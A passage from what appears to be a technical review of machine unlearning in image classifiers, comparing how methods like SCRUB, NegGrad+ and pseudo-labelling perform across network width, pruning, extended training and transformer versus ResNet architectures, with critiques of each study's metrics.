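All these experiments measure forgetting soon after unlearning, but in *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) continued training afterwards. Their main forget set was 500 unusual aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10, chosen using a score for how well networks label an image they have not trained on. An 18-layer ResNet retrained without them labelled just under half of them correctly, and several unlearning methods brought the original network down to about the same accuracy.

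The researchers then fine-tuned each network on the retain set alone, which contained none of the deleted pictures. For SCRUB, random relabelling and Circuit Breakers, accuracy on the deleted pictures jumped from around 50% to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's accuracy stayed the same. The recovery cannot have come from learning about aeroplanes in general, because the retrained model was fine-tuned on the same data. These methods had hidden the memorised labels without erasing them. The same thing happened with unusual images from all ten classes, with a 34-layer network, and on CIFAR-100.

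Typical images showed no such contrast, because the retrained model already labelled nearly all of them correctly. Random forget sets, which consist mostly of typical images, did not show it either. A test on a random forget set could therefore miss this failure.

These results cast doubt on some of the better ToW scores for highly memorised images. Apart from the two relabelling methods, SCRUB scored best on CIFAR-10's highly memorised group, but both SCRUB and random relabelling failed in these experiments. L1-sparse scored worse in that comparison but resisted recovery better. The studies used different settings, so the ranking may not carry over exactly.

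The distance a method moved the network's weights predicted well whether the images would return. SCRUB, random relabelling and Circuit Breakers changed the weights only slightly. Siddiqui and colleagues designed methods that change them more, for instance by adding random noise to every weight and then fine-tuning on the retain set. These methods resisted recovery much better, but the most resistant ones also had the lowest test accuracy.

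## Experiments that vary network width, sparsity or training stage

Zhao and colleagues varied which images they deleted but kept the network size fixed. Alon and Dar tested the effect of size most directly. They trained the same image classifiers at many widths, deleted the same number of images from each, and tuned every unlearning method separately for each width.

Width here means the number of channels in each layer, where a channel is one map of detected features. The widest networks have the standard width, and the narrowest ResNets have 2% of it. These ResNets have 1 channel instead of 64 in the first stage and 10 instead of 512 in the last. The number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width.

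| Network | Dataset | Widths | Deleted images | Classes they came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Tiny ImageNet | 21 | 1,000 | 20 of 200 |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 21 | 500 | 10 of 200 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 21 | 200 | 2 of 10 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 21 | 600 | 3 of 10 |
| Three-layer fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 200 | 2 of 10 |

Each row covers five methods (SCRUB, NegGrad+, L1-sparse, SalUn and random relabelling) and three random seeds. That took 64,656 unlearning runs, most of them to find good settings. Alon and Dar use training-error cut-offs of 0.1% and 10%, which leave a middle group between the overparameterised and underparameterised networks.

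### Tuning for privacy and for bias removal

For each network and method, Alon and Dar choose the settings with the lowest value of

$$S = (1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{goal}} + \lambda\,S_{\text{util}}.$$

$S_{\text{util}}$ is the rise in error on a separate validation set, or zero if the error falls. For the privacy goal, $S_{\text{goal}}$ is the absolute difference between the average loss on the deleted images and the average loss on validation images of the same classes. For bias removal, it is the negative of the error on the deleted images, so more errors give a lower, better score. The formula doesn't require a retrained model, so a real user could compute it.

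The weight $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy a method may give up. In the main bias-removal comparison it is 0.3, so one more point of error on the deleted images offsets up to 2.3 points of validation error. In the main privacy comparison it is 0.1, so a reduction of 0.01 in the loss difference offsets up to 9 points of validation error. The tuning therefore puts privacy far ahead of accuracy unless the loss difference is already tiny. How much accuracy wide networks lose depends partly on this choice of $\lambda$.

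### What narrow and wide networks gain

Unlearning neither helped nor harmed underparameterised networks much. In some cases this was because their losses on the deleted images were already close to their losses on unseen images, so a method only had to avoid making things worse. The memorisation account predicts this for small networks.

Overparameterised networks fit the training images perfectly, so before unlearning, their loss is near zero on the deleted images and much higher on unseen images. Unlearning therefore has to change these networks a good deal, and it usually did, with a drop in accuracy that Alon and Dar consider reasonable. Some methods' privacy scores varied more on wide networks, but even for those methods, the best results came from wide networks.

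There are two reasons to discount this success a little. First, wide networks usually had lower test error before any unlearning, so they would look better on a plot of test error against privacy even if unlearning worked equally well at every width. Alon and Dar remove that advantage by also plotting the changes from each original network, and the wide networks still gained more. Second, the wide networks had more room to gain. If an attack is right 52% of the time on a narrow network and 80% on a wide one, unlearning can improve the first by at most 2 points and the second by at most 30.

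Wide networks again did better at bias removal. Unlearning methods could greatly raise these networks' error on the deleted images without raising test error much. Narrow networks had some natural protection against harmful examples because they never fitted all of them, but Alon and Dar found this protection usually insufficient.

L1-sparse was the exception. It failed at bias removal on wide networks because it trains only on the retain set, and nothing in its objective favours changing the network's predictions on the deleted images. This failure matters less than it may seem to, because a retrained network would also miss the goal by still labelling many of the deleted images correctly. The deleted images in these experiments are ordinary dataset images standing in for harmful ones. If they really were mislabelled, a retrained network would tend to predict different labels for them, and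 the bias-removal goal would agree much better with the usual standard for unlearning.

### Changes near the deleted images and elsewhere

To find out why wide networks did better, Alon and Dar examined where in the space of possible images unlearning changed the predictions. They took the plane through one deleted image and two retained ones, and laid a grid of 50 by 50 points over it. Each point is a blend of the three images. They recorded the label the network gave each point before and after unlearning, and repeated this for 300 planes.

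Two scores summarise the result. Writing $f_0$ for the original model and $f_u$ for the unlearned one,

$$S_{\text{far}} = \text{share of points with } f_0(x) = f_u(x), \text{ among points farther than } \delta \text{ from every deleted image},$$

$$C_{\text{prox}} = \text{share of points with } f_0(x) \neq f_u(x), \text{ among points within } \delta \text{ of a deleted image}.$$

The reported results use a distance $\delta$ of 10, equivalent to changing each of an image's 3,072 input values by about 0.18. For bias removal, both scores should be high, meaning that unlearning changed the network's answers close to the deleted images but not elsewhere. For privacy, both scores should match those of a network of the same width retrained without the images.

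Overparameterised networks usually came closer to these targets, except when L1-sparse was used for bias removal. Alon and Dar take this as evidence that wide networks succeed because of local edits.

The measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the experiment doesn't vary how local the edits are while keeping the width fixed. $S_{\text{far}}$ might also be high for wide networks simply because they keep more of their predictions under any further training, whether or not it removes anything. This would be consistent with earlier work, cited by Alon and Dar, which found that very wide networks end up with similar decision regions in different training runs. A useful control would be to continue training each network on all its data and measure the same scores.

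### Limits of the width experiments

The privacy results depend on an attack that fits a logistic regression to the losses. Such a regression does no better than guessing when the deleted and unseen images have the same average loss, and the tuning score is designed to make those averages equal. Suppose half of the deleted images had a loss of 0, the other half had a loss of 4, and every unseen image had a loss of 2. The attack would score 0.5, the ideal result, although anyone who looked for extreme losses could identify every deleted image. This may inflate the privacy results most for wide networks, since their losses on the deleted images need the largest correction.

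Matching the losses also differs from matching a retrained network. Alon and Dar trained 291 networks without the deleted images and show those networks' results for comparison, but they did not tune unlearning to match these networks or measure how far the unlearned networks were from them. A network could pass the privacy test and still make different errors from a retrained one.

The forget sets also come from only a few classes. A method that damaged those classes overall could still get a good privacy score, because it would raise the loss on deleted and unseen images together. In the ResNet-34 experiment, even getting every test image in the 20 affected classes wrong would lower average test accuracy by at most 10 points. Deletion requests spread across all classes would make such damage easier to detect.

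The experiments vary width but not depth, and none of the networks is wider than standard. They include no vision transformers, which Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou tested at different sizes. Training used no cropped or flipped copies of images, and their absence probably increased memorisation. The results therefore apply to convolutional and fully connected networks up to standard width, and are only weak evidence about much wider ones.

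### Pruning before unlearning

Pruning a large network is another way to vary the number of weights. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, proposed pruning before unlearning. Their preferred method, one-shot magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero in a single step.

The table shows results for unlearning a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from three networks. The forget gap is estimated as the retrained network's accuracy on the retained images minus its accuracy on the deleted ones. The last column is the average difference between the fine-tuned and retrained networks on four measures: accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, and a membership inference score. Each cell lists the full network's result first, then the pruned network's.

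| Network | Weights pruned | Retrained test accuracy | Estimated forget gap in points | Difference after fine-tuning in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20s (small) | 90% | 91.1% → 86.5% | 8.0 → 4.7 | 3.0 → 2.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 95% | 94.4% → 93.3% | 5.4 → 6.8 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 95% | 93.6% → 93.8% | 5.8 → 5.1 | 1.6 → 1.4 |

Pruning brought every network closer to the retrained network it was compared with, but for ResNet-18 part of the improvement came from the retrained network becoming less accurate. Jia and colleagues compare each pruned network with a retrained network that is also pruned. After fine-tuning, the full ResNet-18 had 90.1% test accuracy and the pruned one had 90.3%. The gap in test accuracy between the fine-tuned and retrained networks fell from 4.3 points to 3.0, mostly because pruning lowered the retrained network's accuracy.

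Less memorisation can't explain the rest of ResNet-18's improvement, since its forget gap grew slightly. Removing weights reduces the amount to unlearn only when it leaves the network too small for its data, and the pruned ResNet-18 was still large enough. After 95% pruning, it kept roughly 560,000 of its about 11 million weights. At Song and Ye's rate, that is more than twice the number needed to memorise random labels for all of CIFAR-10, and the pruned network did fit all its training images. The small network could fit only 92% of the retained images after pruning, and its forget gap fell by more than 3 points.

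Comparing the full networks also provides a small test of size, and the results agree with Alon and Dar's. ResNet-50 ended closest to its retrained version, and the smallest network ended furthest from its own. Unlike Alon and Dar's scores, this comparison uses a retrained network as the standard, but three networks of different designs are too few to establish a trend.

On harder data, pruning helped much less. When Jia and colleagues deleted a random 10% of CIFAR-100, the fine-tuned ResNet-18 still labelled 99% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 75% for a retrained one. After 95% pruning, the figures were 92% and 72%, so the gap shrank only from 24 points to 20. L1-sparse did better, with 79% accuracy on the deleted images, but its test accuracy was 3 points below the retrained network's.

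Unlearning depends on how the pruned weights are chosen, not just how many are removed. Iterative pruning, which alternates training and pruning many times, gave the most accurate sparse networks but did not make fine-tuning better at unlearning. The forgetting measures got worse as more weights were removed. Jia and colleagues' explanation is that repeated training lets the images to be deleted influence which weights survive.

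Jia and colleagues also derive a bound for one method, gradient ascent, which raises the loss on a deleted example. The distance between the resulting weights and those of a retrained network is at most on the order of

$$\eta^2\, t\, \lVert m \odot (\theta_t - \theta_0) \rVert_2\, \sigma(m),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ the number of training steps and $\theta_t - \theta_0$ the change in the weights since the start of training. The mask $m$ sets pruned weights to zero, and $\sigma(m)$ measures how sharply the loss curves along the weights that remain. Pruning more weights leaves fewer terms in the norm, so the bound tends to shrink. A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error, however, and the derivation drops higher-order terms.

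### Later work on sparse networks

If the deleted images affected which weights were pruned, removing their influence might require pruning different weights. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, tested this by pruning 60% of a ResNet-18's weights, then deleting 5% of the data and training and pruning again. The two sets of pruned weights overlapped by only about 58%. They take this as evidence that the deleted data affected which weights were pruned.

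The overlap is hard to interpret without a control. If it means the share of one network's pruned weights that are also pruned in the other, two unrelated choices would overlap by 60%. Training twice on the same data with different seeds might therefore give a similar overlap. The finding shows that pruning choices are unstable, but it does not separate the effect of the deleted images from chance.

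Xiao and colleagues propose reviving the pruned weights with small values, applying an unlearning method to the full network, and then pruning again, so that the set of pruned weights can change. At 60% sparsity, the procedure had little effect on how far the network's remaining weights differed from those of a retrained and repruned network. This divergence was 19.7 before unlearning and at least 19.3 afterwards with five of the six methods they tried. The sixth, Fisher forgetting, lowered it to 16.9.

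Their tests of membership inference matter more for comparing networks of different sizes. Adding or removing a few examples from the attack's training data could move some of its scores anywhere between 0 and 1. This can happen when losses on training and test images are so similar that the attack does best by guessing whichever group is slightly larger. A tiny change in the group sizes can then flip its answer for every deleted image at once. Small networks that leak little information are the most likely to have this problem. Alon and Dar's score should be less affected, because it measures accuracy on groups of equal size and would stay near 0.5.

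*PruneForget* (Tai, Zheng and Yeh, 2026) prunes and unlearns at the same time. It scores each group of weights by how strongly the group affects the loss on the deleted images relative to the retained ones. Groups with high scores get a larger penalty during training and are more likely to be pruned. The resulting networks came very close to networks that were retrained and then pruned.

One of their baselines may be more informative about pruning itself. They chose a random 10% of CIFAR-10 for deletion from a ResNet-18, then pruned the original network without applying any unlearning method. It misclassified 5.2% of the deleted images, compared with 6.0% for the network retrained before pruning. If the original network had fitted all of those images, pruning and the accompanying training closed about 85% of the forget gap. Applying a separate unlearning method after pruning moved the error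 on these images further from the retrained network's, to 21%. As Tai and colleagues note, L1-sparse pushes weights towards zero without removing them, so its success is not evidence that smaller networks are easier to unlearn from.

### Training long after the network fits its data

Training can also change a network a great deal without changing its number of weights. In *grokking*, a network first fits its training data, but its accuracy on new data stays mediocre until it jumps after much longer training. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, saved networks before and after this jump and applied the same unlearning methods to both. The networks saved after the jump had received five to six times as much training.

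One experiment tested unlearning 15% or 50% of the images in two CIFAR-10 classes, using a small convolutional network and a method that alternates between raising the forget loss and lowering the retain loss. At 15%, the network from late in training took 5 to 8 steps to forget the images, and the network from early in training took 15 to 20. The late network was faster even though its accuracy on those images started at 100%, compared with 74% for the early network, and so had further to fall. At 50%, there was little difference between the two.

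The ResNet results show how different the two starting points were. These accuracies are for the 15% forget set.

| Network | Forget set | Retain set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, original | 86% | 79% | 74% |
| Early, after SCRUB | 85% | 79% | 73% |
| Late, original | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Late, after SCRUB | 79% | 90% | 82% |

The early ResNet fitted only 79% of the retained images, so the comparison includes a network that did not fully fit its data. By Alon and Dar's cut-offs, this network counts as underparameterised, although it has the same number of parameters as the late one. Like their narrow networks, it gained and lost almost nothing from SCRUB. The late network changed much more and lost 10 points on the retain set.

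The gap between retain and test accuracy was about 6 points for the early network and 19 for the late one. Longer training therefore left more to unlearn, yet the deleted images were easier to remove. This supports the idea that the amount to remove and the difficulty of removing it are separate.

Liang and Li suggest that long training separates the parts of the network that handle different images. They compared the directions of the weight changes for forget and retain examples, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity fell from 0.990 to 0.521 in the small network and from 0.999 to 0.426 in the ResNet. The overlap between the internal representations of the two sets also fell, from 0.459 to 0.129. With less similar weight changes, raising the loss on the forget examples should do less damage to the retain examples. The paper gives the same two ResNet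 similarities for SVHN as for CIFAR-10, so it is unclear whether these are separate measurements.

SVHN provides a fairer comparison because both networks fitted essentially all of the retained images. But Liang and Li treat lower accuracy on the deleted images as better, and here that standard is badly misleading. After deleting 15%, a retrained network labelled 84% of the deleted images correctly. Gradient ascent reduced this to 6% in the late network and 12% in the early one, and cut the late network's test accuracy from 93% to 48%. On the ToW score, the late network gets about 0.09 and the early one 0.05. Leaving the late network unchanged would score 0.67. The late network did suffer less damage, but neither result was successful unlearning. (The retrained network fitted only 87% of its own training images, so it is an imperfect standard too.)

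Much of the late network's advantage on SVHN may not require such long training. Liang and Li also trained a network with an optimiser that looks for flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. After gradient ascent, this network kept 41% to 47% accuracy on retained and test images, compared with 25% to 29% for the early network and about 48% for the late one.

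The benefit of late training also shrank when the deleted images came from all ten CIFAR-10 classes. With gradient ascent and 15% of the images deleted, forget-set accuracy was 61% for the late network and 63% for the early one. A forget set drawn from only a few classes may be easier to separate from the rest of the data, which is also a reason for caution about Alon and Dar's results.

Liang and Li found a related difference within one language model, where answers learned early in training were easier to unlearn than those learned late. They trained Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, on TOFU's invented author profiles for 100 passes. After 20 passes, the loss on some answers was already close to its final value, while the loss on others still had far to fall. After gradient ascent on 50 examples, a score for how much of the deleted text could be extracted fell from 0.60 to 0.34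 for the early-learned answers, but only to 0.52 for the late-learned ones. The early-learned answers were slightly longer, which Liang and Li take as evidence that they were not simply easier. This evidence is weak, because a long answer can still be easy to predict from similar profiles. If the late-learned answers were the ones the model had to memorise individually, memorised text was harder to remove here, the opposite of what Baluta and colleagues found with random strings.

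## Comparisons across datasets, architectures and sizes

The width and sparsity experiments used convolutional and fully connected networks. Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, add a complication because they usually start from weights already trained on another dataset. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou compared unlearning on several vision transformers with earlier results on ResNets.

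### Transformers and ResNets on the same data

The three main transformers were ViT-Small, which relates every image patch to every other; Swin-Tiny, which relates patches within local windows and merges them in later layers; and DINOv2-Small, which learned its features from unlabelled images. All three were pretrained, then trained further on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

Each forget set contained 3,000 images: the 1,000 least memorised, 1,000 from the middle of the ranking and the 1,000 most memorised. The rankings came from confidence during training and holdout retraining, two of the less compute-intensive substitutes for memorisation scores. The table shows how many of the deleted images the retrained networks still labelled correctly.

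| Retrained network | CIFAR-10, confidence | CIFAR-10, holdout | CIFAR-100, confidence | CIFAR-100, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50% | 63% | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | – | – | 64% | 70% |
| ViT-Small | 94% | 89% | 69% | 69% |
| Swin-Tiny | 92% | 86% | 70% | 70% |
| DINOv2-Small | 89% | 92% | 58% | 59% |

On CIFAR-10, the transformers had far less to unlearn than ResNet-18. The researchers attribute this to pretraining, which gave the transformers features that work on images they have not trained on. On CIFAR-100, the difference almost disappeared.

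The two ResNets showed the opposite of the expected effect of dataset complexity. The retrained network did worse on CIFAR-10's deleted images than on CIFAR-100's, probably because of how the images were chosen. A forget set of fixed size, taken partly from the top of the ranking, reflects how strongly a network memorises its most memorised images, but not how many such images the dataset contains. In the 2024 experiments with true memorisation scores, the same two networks averaged 66% on CIFAR-10's three groups and 52% on CIFAR-100's.

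The next table gives ToW scores for the forget sets chosen by holdout retraining. All three methods worked in stages, using RUM. The paper gives no do-nothing scores for the ResNets.

| Dataset and network | Doing nothing | Fine-tuning | NegGrad+ | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | – | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Small | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-Tiny | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
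| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | – | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Small | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100, Swin-Tiny | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-100, DINOv2-Small | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The transformers had more to unlearn on CIFAR-100, but their results there were not always worse. NegGrad+ brought Swin-Tiny to about 0.98 on both datasets, although the unmodified network scored much lower on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning did worse on CIFAR-100 with every type of network.

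Fine-tuning also failed in different ways on the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the easier dataset, it brought ViT-Small's accuracy on the deleted images within 1.4 points of the retrained network's, but left test accuracy 5.5 points too low. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy was only 1.1 points too low, but the network still labelled 81% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 69% for the retrained network.

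A model can have a nearly perfect ToW score and still show traces of training on the deleted images. After NegGrad+, Swin-Tiny labelled 70% of the deleted CIFAR-100 images correctly, the same as the network retrained without them. But a membership inference attack classified only 31% of them as unseen, compared with 39% for the retrained network. After SalUn, the attack classified 62% as unseen, far more than for the retrained network.

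The researchers conclude that fine-tuning suits ViT and that NegGrad+ suits Swin. The claim about Swin fits the table well, but the claim about ViT depends on the measure. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ gave ViT-Small the better ToW score, while fine-tuning gave it the better ToW-MIA score. LetheViT, a method designed for vision transformers, did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning on ViT-Small and Swin-Tiny when both methods used RUM.

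All the networks did well on SVHN, a house-number dataset that is larger but simpler than the CIFAR datasets. Splitting an unlearning request into a series of five or ten smaller ones did little harm. On CIFAR-100, ToW for NegGrad+ fell from 0.95 to 0.92 over ten rounds with both ViT-Small and Swin-Tiny.

### Smaller transformers can have more to unlearn

Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou also compared two sizes of each main transformer family on CIFAR-10, again using ToW and holdout retraining.

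| Network | Parameters | Doing nothing | Fine-tuning | NegGrad+ | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 5.5 million | 0.773 | 0.862 | 0.957 | 0.846 |
| ViT-Small | 21.6 million | 0.891 | 0.928 | 0.916 | 0.956 |
| Swin-Tiny | 27.5 million | 0.862 | 0.923 | 0.977 | 0.961 |
| Swin-Small | 48.8 million | 0.886 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.950 |

In both families, the smaller network started further from its retrained version. This contradicts the simple claim that small networks are stable because they memorise little. It is compatible with a narrower claim about networks that are small relative to their dataset, because ViT-Tiny is not small relative to CIFAR-10. Even at Song and Ye's low storage rate, it could hold all of the dataset's labels about 26 times over. Once a network can fit its training data, extra size may reduce average memorisation, as it did in Lukasik and colleagues' ResNets.

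Models that were further from their retrained versions before unlearning were not always further from them afterwards. With NegGrad+, ViT-Tiny ended closer to its retrained version than ViT-Small did to its own, but with fine-tuning or SalUn it ended further away.

The paper describes ViT-Small and Swin-Tiny as a "sweet spot" between too little capacity and too much, but two sizes per family are not enough to show this. The paper also lists unlearning settings only for ViT-Small and Swin-Tiny. If the other two networks used the same settings, ViT-Small and Swin-Tiny would have had an advantage. Alon and Dar avoided this problem by tuning each width separately. The suggestion that Swin-Small overfits is based on its lower ToW-MIA scores after unlearning, but its score before unlearning was slightly better than Swin-Tiny's.

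A harder test used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which the transformers had not seen in pretraining. The researchers deleted 3,000 and treated the other 47,000 as both retain and test data, so ToW had two factors instead of three.

| Network | Parameters | Fine-tuning | NegGrad+ | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Small | 49 million | 0.780 | 0.819 | 0.743 |
| Swin-Base | 88 million | 0.808 | 0.837 | 0.746 |
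| ViT-Base | 85 million | 0.843 | 0.842 | 0.773 |

Dropping a factor can only raise the score, yet all of these scores are well below NegGrad+'s 0.98 for Swin-Tiny on CIFAR-100. The researchers point to the richer images and the greater overlap between the forget and retain sets as reasons. The number of images per class may also matter, since this set is no larger than CIFAR-100's training set but has 1,000 classes, with 50 images in each instead of 500.

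Swin-Base scored slightly higher than Swin-Small with every method. Without scores for both networks before unlearning, we can't tell whether the larger one was easier to unlearn from or just started closer to its retrained version.

### Pretraining as a confounder

Pretraining makes it hard to compare a pretrained transformer with a ResNet trained from scratch. ViT-Small has about twice as many parameters as ResNet-18 and much less to unlearn on CIFAR-10, but this may be due to pretraining rather than size.

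Pretraining also affects the retrained network used for comparison. The retrained transformers started from the same pretrained weights as the originals, so retraining removed only what the network had learned from the deleted images during later training. This comparison is reasonable if the deleted images were not in the pretraining data. In one experiment in *The Unseen Threat* (2026), a ResNet-18 trained first on all of CIFAR-10 and then on 200 images from each of five CIFAR-10 classes. If the retrained network also started from the CIFAR-10 weights, it had probably already trained on the deleted images, which would make the forget gap look too small.

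Some studies use pretraining only for their hardest dataset. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* used the same two architectures for MNIST and CIFAR, so the difference between those datasets cannot come from network size. But it used a pretrained ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet, and the pretraining may make this dataset look easier than it is.

The ImageNet validation experiment has a similar problem. Retrained versions of ResNet-50 and Swin-Small both labelled about 69% of the deleted images correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefits of pretraining shrink on complex data. But a ResNet-50 that had learned 1,000 classes from about 47 images each would be very unlikely to reach 69% on images it had never seen. It was probably pretrained too, and if so, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of pretraining.

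*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* avoids the problem by training every network from scratch. Its main experiments compare an 11-million-parameter ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 28-million-parameter Swin-T on Tiny ImageNet. The table shows results for deleting a random 10% of the training images. The average difference covers accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets and the success of a membership inference attack that adjusts for how hard each image is.

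| | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Swin-T, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original network's test accuracy | 94% | 61% |
| Retrained network's accuracy on the forget set | 94% | 60% |
| Attack score on the original network (0.5 is guessing) | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Average difference from retraining: doing nothing | 3.9 points | 19.6 points |
| Average difference: fine-tuning | 2.8 points | 6.3 points |
| Average difference: best method | 1.5 points | 3.1 points |
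| Test accuracy lost by fine-tuning, relative to retraining | 3.6 points | 8.3 points |

Both original networks fitted essentially all their training images, so the forget gaps were about 6 and 40 points. These are close to the gaps between training and test accuracy, as expected under the memorisation account when deletions are random. The best method closed a larger share of the forget gap on Tiny ImageNet, but still ended further from retraining there. Deleting only 1% of the images gave a similar contrast.

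The study also measured how much the original and retrained networks' predictions differed on individual images. For ResNet-18, they differed about 1.5 times as much on deleted images as on unseen ones, which means that much of the difference would have been there even if the original network had not trained on the deleted images. For Swin-T, the ratio was 3.9. Unlearning requires larger changes in Swin-T than in ResNet-18, but they are more concentrated on the deleted images.

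Both the architecture and the dataset changed between these experiments. Additional tests with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet help separate their effects. On CIFAR-100, several methods still reached similar compromises between accuracy and forgetting, and on Tiny ImageNet the differences between methods were only somewhat clearer. The trade-off was sharpest with Swin-T, so the architecture probably accounts for some of it. None of these studies tested the effect of pretraining directly by training the same transformer on the same data with and without it.

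### Removing whole classes from ImageNet

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, used ImageNet's full training set of about 1.28 million images. They removed 100 to 300 of its 1,000 classes, mainly from a ResNet-50 trained from scratch.

The original network labelled about 80% of its training images and 76% of its test images correctly. For deleting random images rather than whole classes, the expected forget gap would therefore be only about 4 points, smaller than for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The gap is small even though ImageNet is much harder, because this network did not fit all of its training images. The gap also depends on training. Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores for ImageNet imply an average gap of roughly 10 points or more.

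Kim and colleagues scored the unlearned networks using ToW, to which they added a fourth factor for test images from the deleted classes. The results below are for removing 100 random classes.

| Method | Score | Accuracy on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.00 | 76% |
| DUCK | 0.96 | 75% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.94 | 80% |
| SCRUB | 0.80 | 67% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.78 | 80% |
| SalUn | 0.15 | 20% |
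| Random relabelling | 0.12 | 14% |

SalUn and random relabelling did well on CIFAR-10 but almost destroyed the ImageNet network. In this study, both methods trained only on the forget set, with no retained images to limit the damage. Pseudo-labelling didn't use retained images either, yet its results were close to those of retraining, and it took 30 minutes rather than about 78 hours. It labels each deleted image with the retained class to which the original network gives the highest probability, which probably requires much smaller changes to the network than a random label does. The failure of the other two methods therefore doesn't show that ImageNet networks are inherently hard to unlearn from.

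The networks' internal features looked less convincing as evidence of unlearning. Kim and colleagues compared them using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks represent the same images and equals 100% for identical representations. On separate pictures of household and office objects, the original network's similarity to the retrained one was 89.8%. Pseudo-labelling raised it only to 91.6% and DUCK to 90.7%. On ImageNet, every method left the network more similar to the original than to the retrained one. Several methods gave nearly the same results when they changed only the final layer.

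Kim and colleagues conclude that these methods adjust the classifier without removing the underlying knowledge. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison between two networks retrained from different seeds. Those two would be less than 100% similar, and an unlearned network could not be expected to resemble a retrained one more closely than they resemble each other. The original and unlearned networks also share a random starting point, which may make them look alike for reasons unrelated to the deleted classes.

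A harder version of the test addresses part of this objection. The researchers deleted the ImageNet classes most similar to the pictures used to compare features, so that the original and retrained networks differed more. As the number of deleted classes rose from 100 to 300, the accuracy scores of pseudo-labelling and DUCK barely changed, but their feature scores fell.

Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou found much the same in transformers after deleting individual images. Unlearning with a high ToW score did not necessarily bring a network's features closer to the retrained network's. They conclude that successful unlearning need not reproduce those features. That seems right for a few deleted images, since Kim and colleagues acknowledge that removing a single image is unlikely to change the features noticeably. But unchanged features don't show that the images have been unlearned, and Siddiqui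 and colleagues found that deleted labels can return when a method changes the weights only slightly.

Pretraining complicates the ImageNet results for transformers too. Kim and colleagues started Swin-T and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes the usual 1,000 classes, so the retrained versions had probably learned about the deleted classes before retraining began.

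### Small models on simple data

Few studies compare a very small model on simple data with a larger one on harder data. Crivoi and Ionescu (2025) come close to this comparison in *Machine Unlearning in the Era of Quantum Machine Learning*, using models that combine ordinary network layers with a simulated quantum circuit. They conclude that shallow circuits are stable under unlearning because they memorise little, while unlearning in larger models on harder data involves stronger trade-offs.

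| | Iris | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Measurements of flowers | Handwritten digits | Pictures of clothing |
| Classes | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Examples used per class | 50 in the full dataset | 200 | 800 |
| Qubits in the circuit | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Test accuracy after deleting 2% | 90–100% | 73–77% | 67–87% |
| Predictions matching the retrained model | 87–97% | 83–86% | 67–89% |

The Iris model had only about 155 parameters, and its test accuracy stayed between 90% and 100% with all eleven methods. Every test accuracy is a multiple of 1/30, so the test set apparently contained 30 flowers, and the highest and lowest accuracies differ by only three flowers. The deleted 2% would also have been only two or three flowers, too few to measure forgetting reliably.

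The differences between methods did not grow steadily with model size either. Test accuracy varied least on MNIST. On the retained examples, the predicted probabilities of the unlearned and retrained models differed more for Iris than for MNIST. Crivoi and Ionescu's claim of stability therefore holds for the Iris test set but not for the retained Iris examples.

Some indirect evidence supports the memorisation explanation. After one of the better methods, the Iris model was about as accurate on test examples as on retained ones, while the other two models were 7 to 8 points less accurate on test examples. But for this 2% test, the study does not report the original models' accuracy or any accuracy on the deleted examples, so we can't calculate the forget gap. Model size, circuit depth, number of classes and amount of data also all changed together, and any of them could have caused the result.

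*Learning to Unlearn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests even simpler models on far more data. It removes single examples from logistic regression and from a network with ten hidden neurons, using datasets of up to 11 million examples. It mostly compares test accuracy, which the loss of one example among millions could hardly change. It also removes 10 to 3,000 images from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The method's ToW was 0.80 for 10 images, 1.00 for 100, 0.88 for 1,000 and 0.99 for 3,000. With ten images, one changed answer moves forget accuracy by 10 points, so the 0.80 may reflect different answers on just two images.

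The paper divides unlearning problems into four types by the size of the model and of the dataset, and calls complex models on large datasets the most challenging. That ranking is about how much computation unlearning requires. On the memorisation account, a complex model trained on a small dataset could have more to unlearn about each example.

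## Studies of language and vision-language models of different sizes

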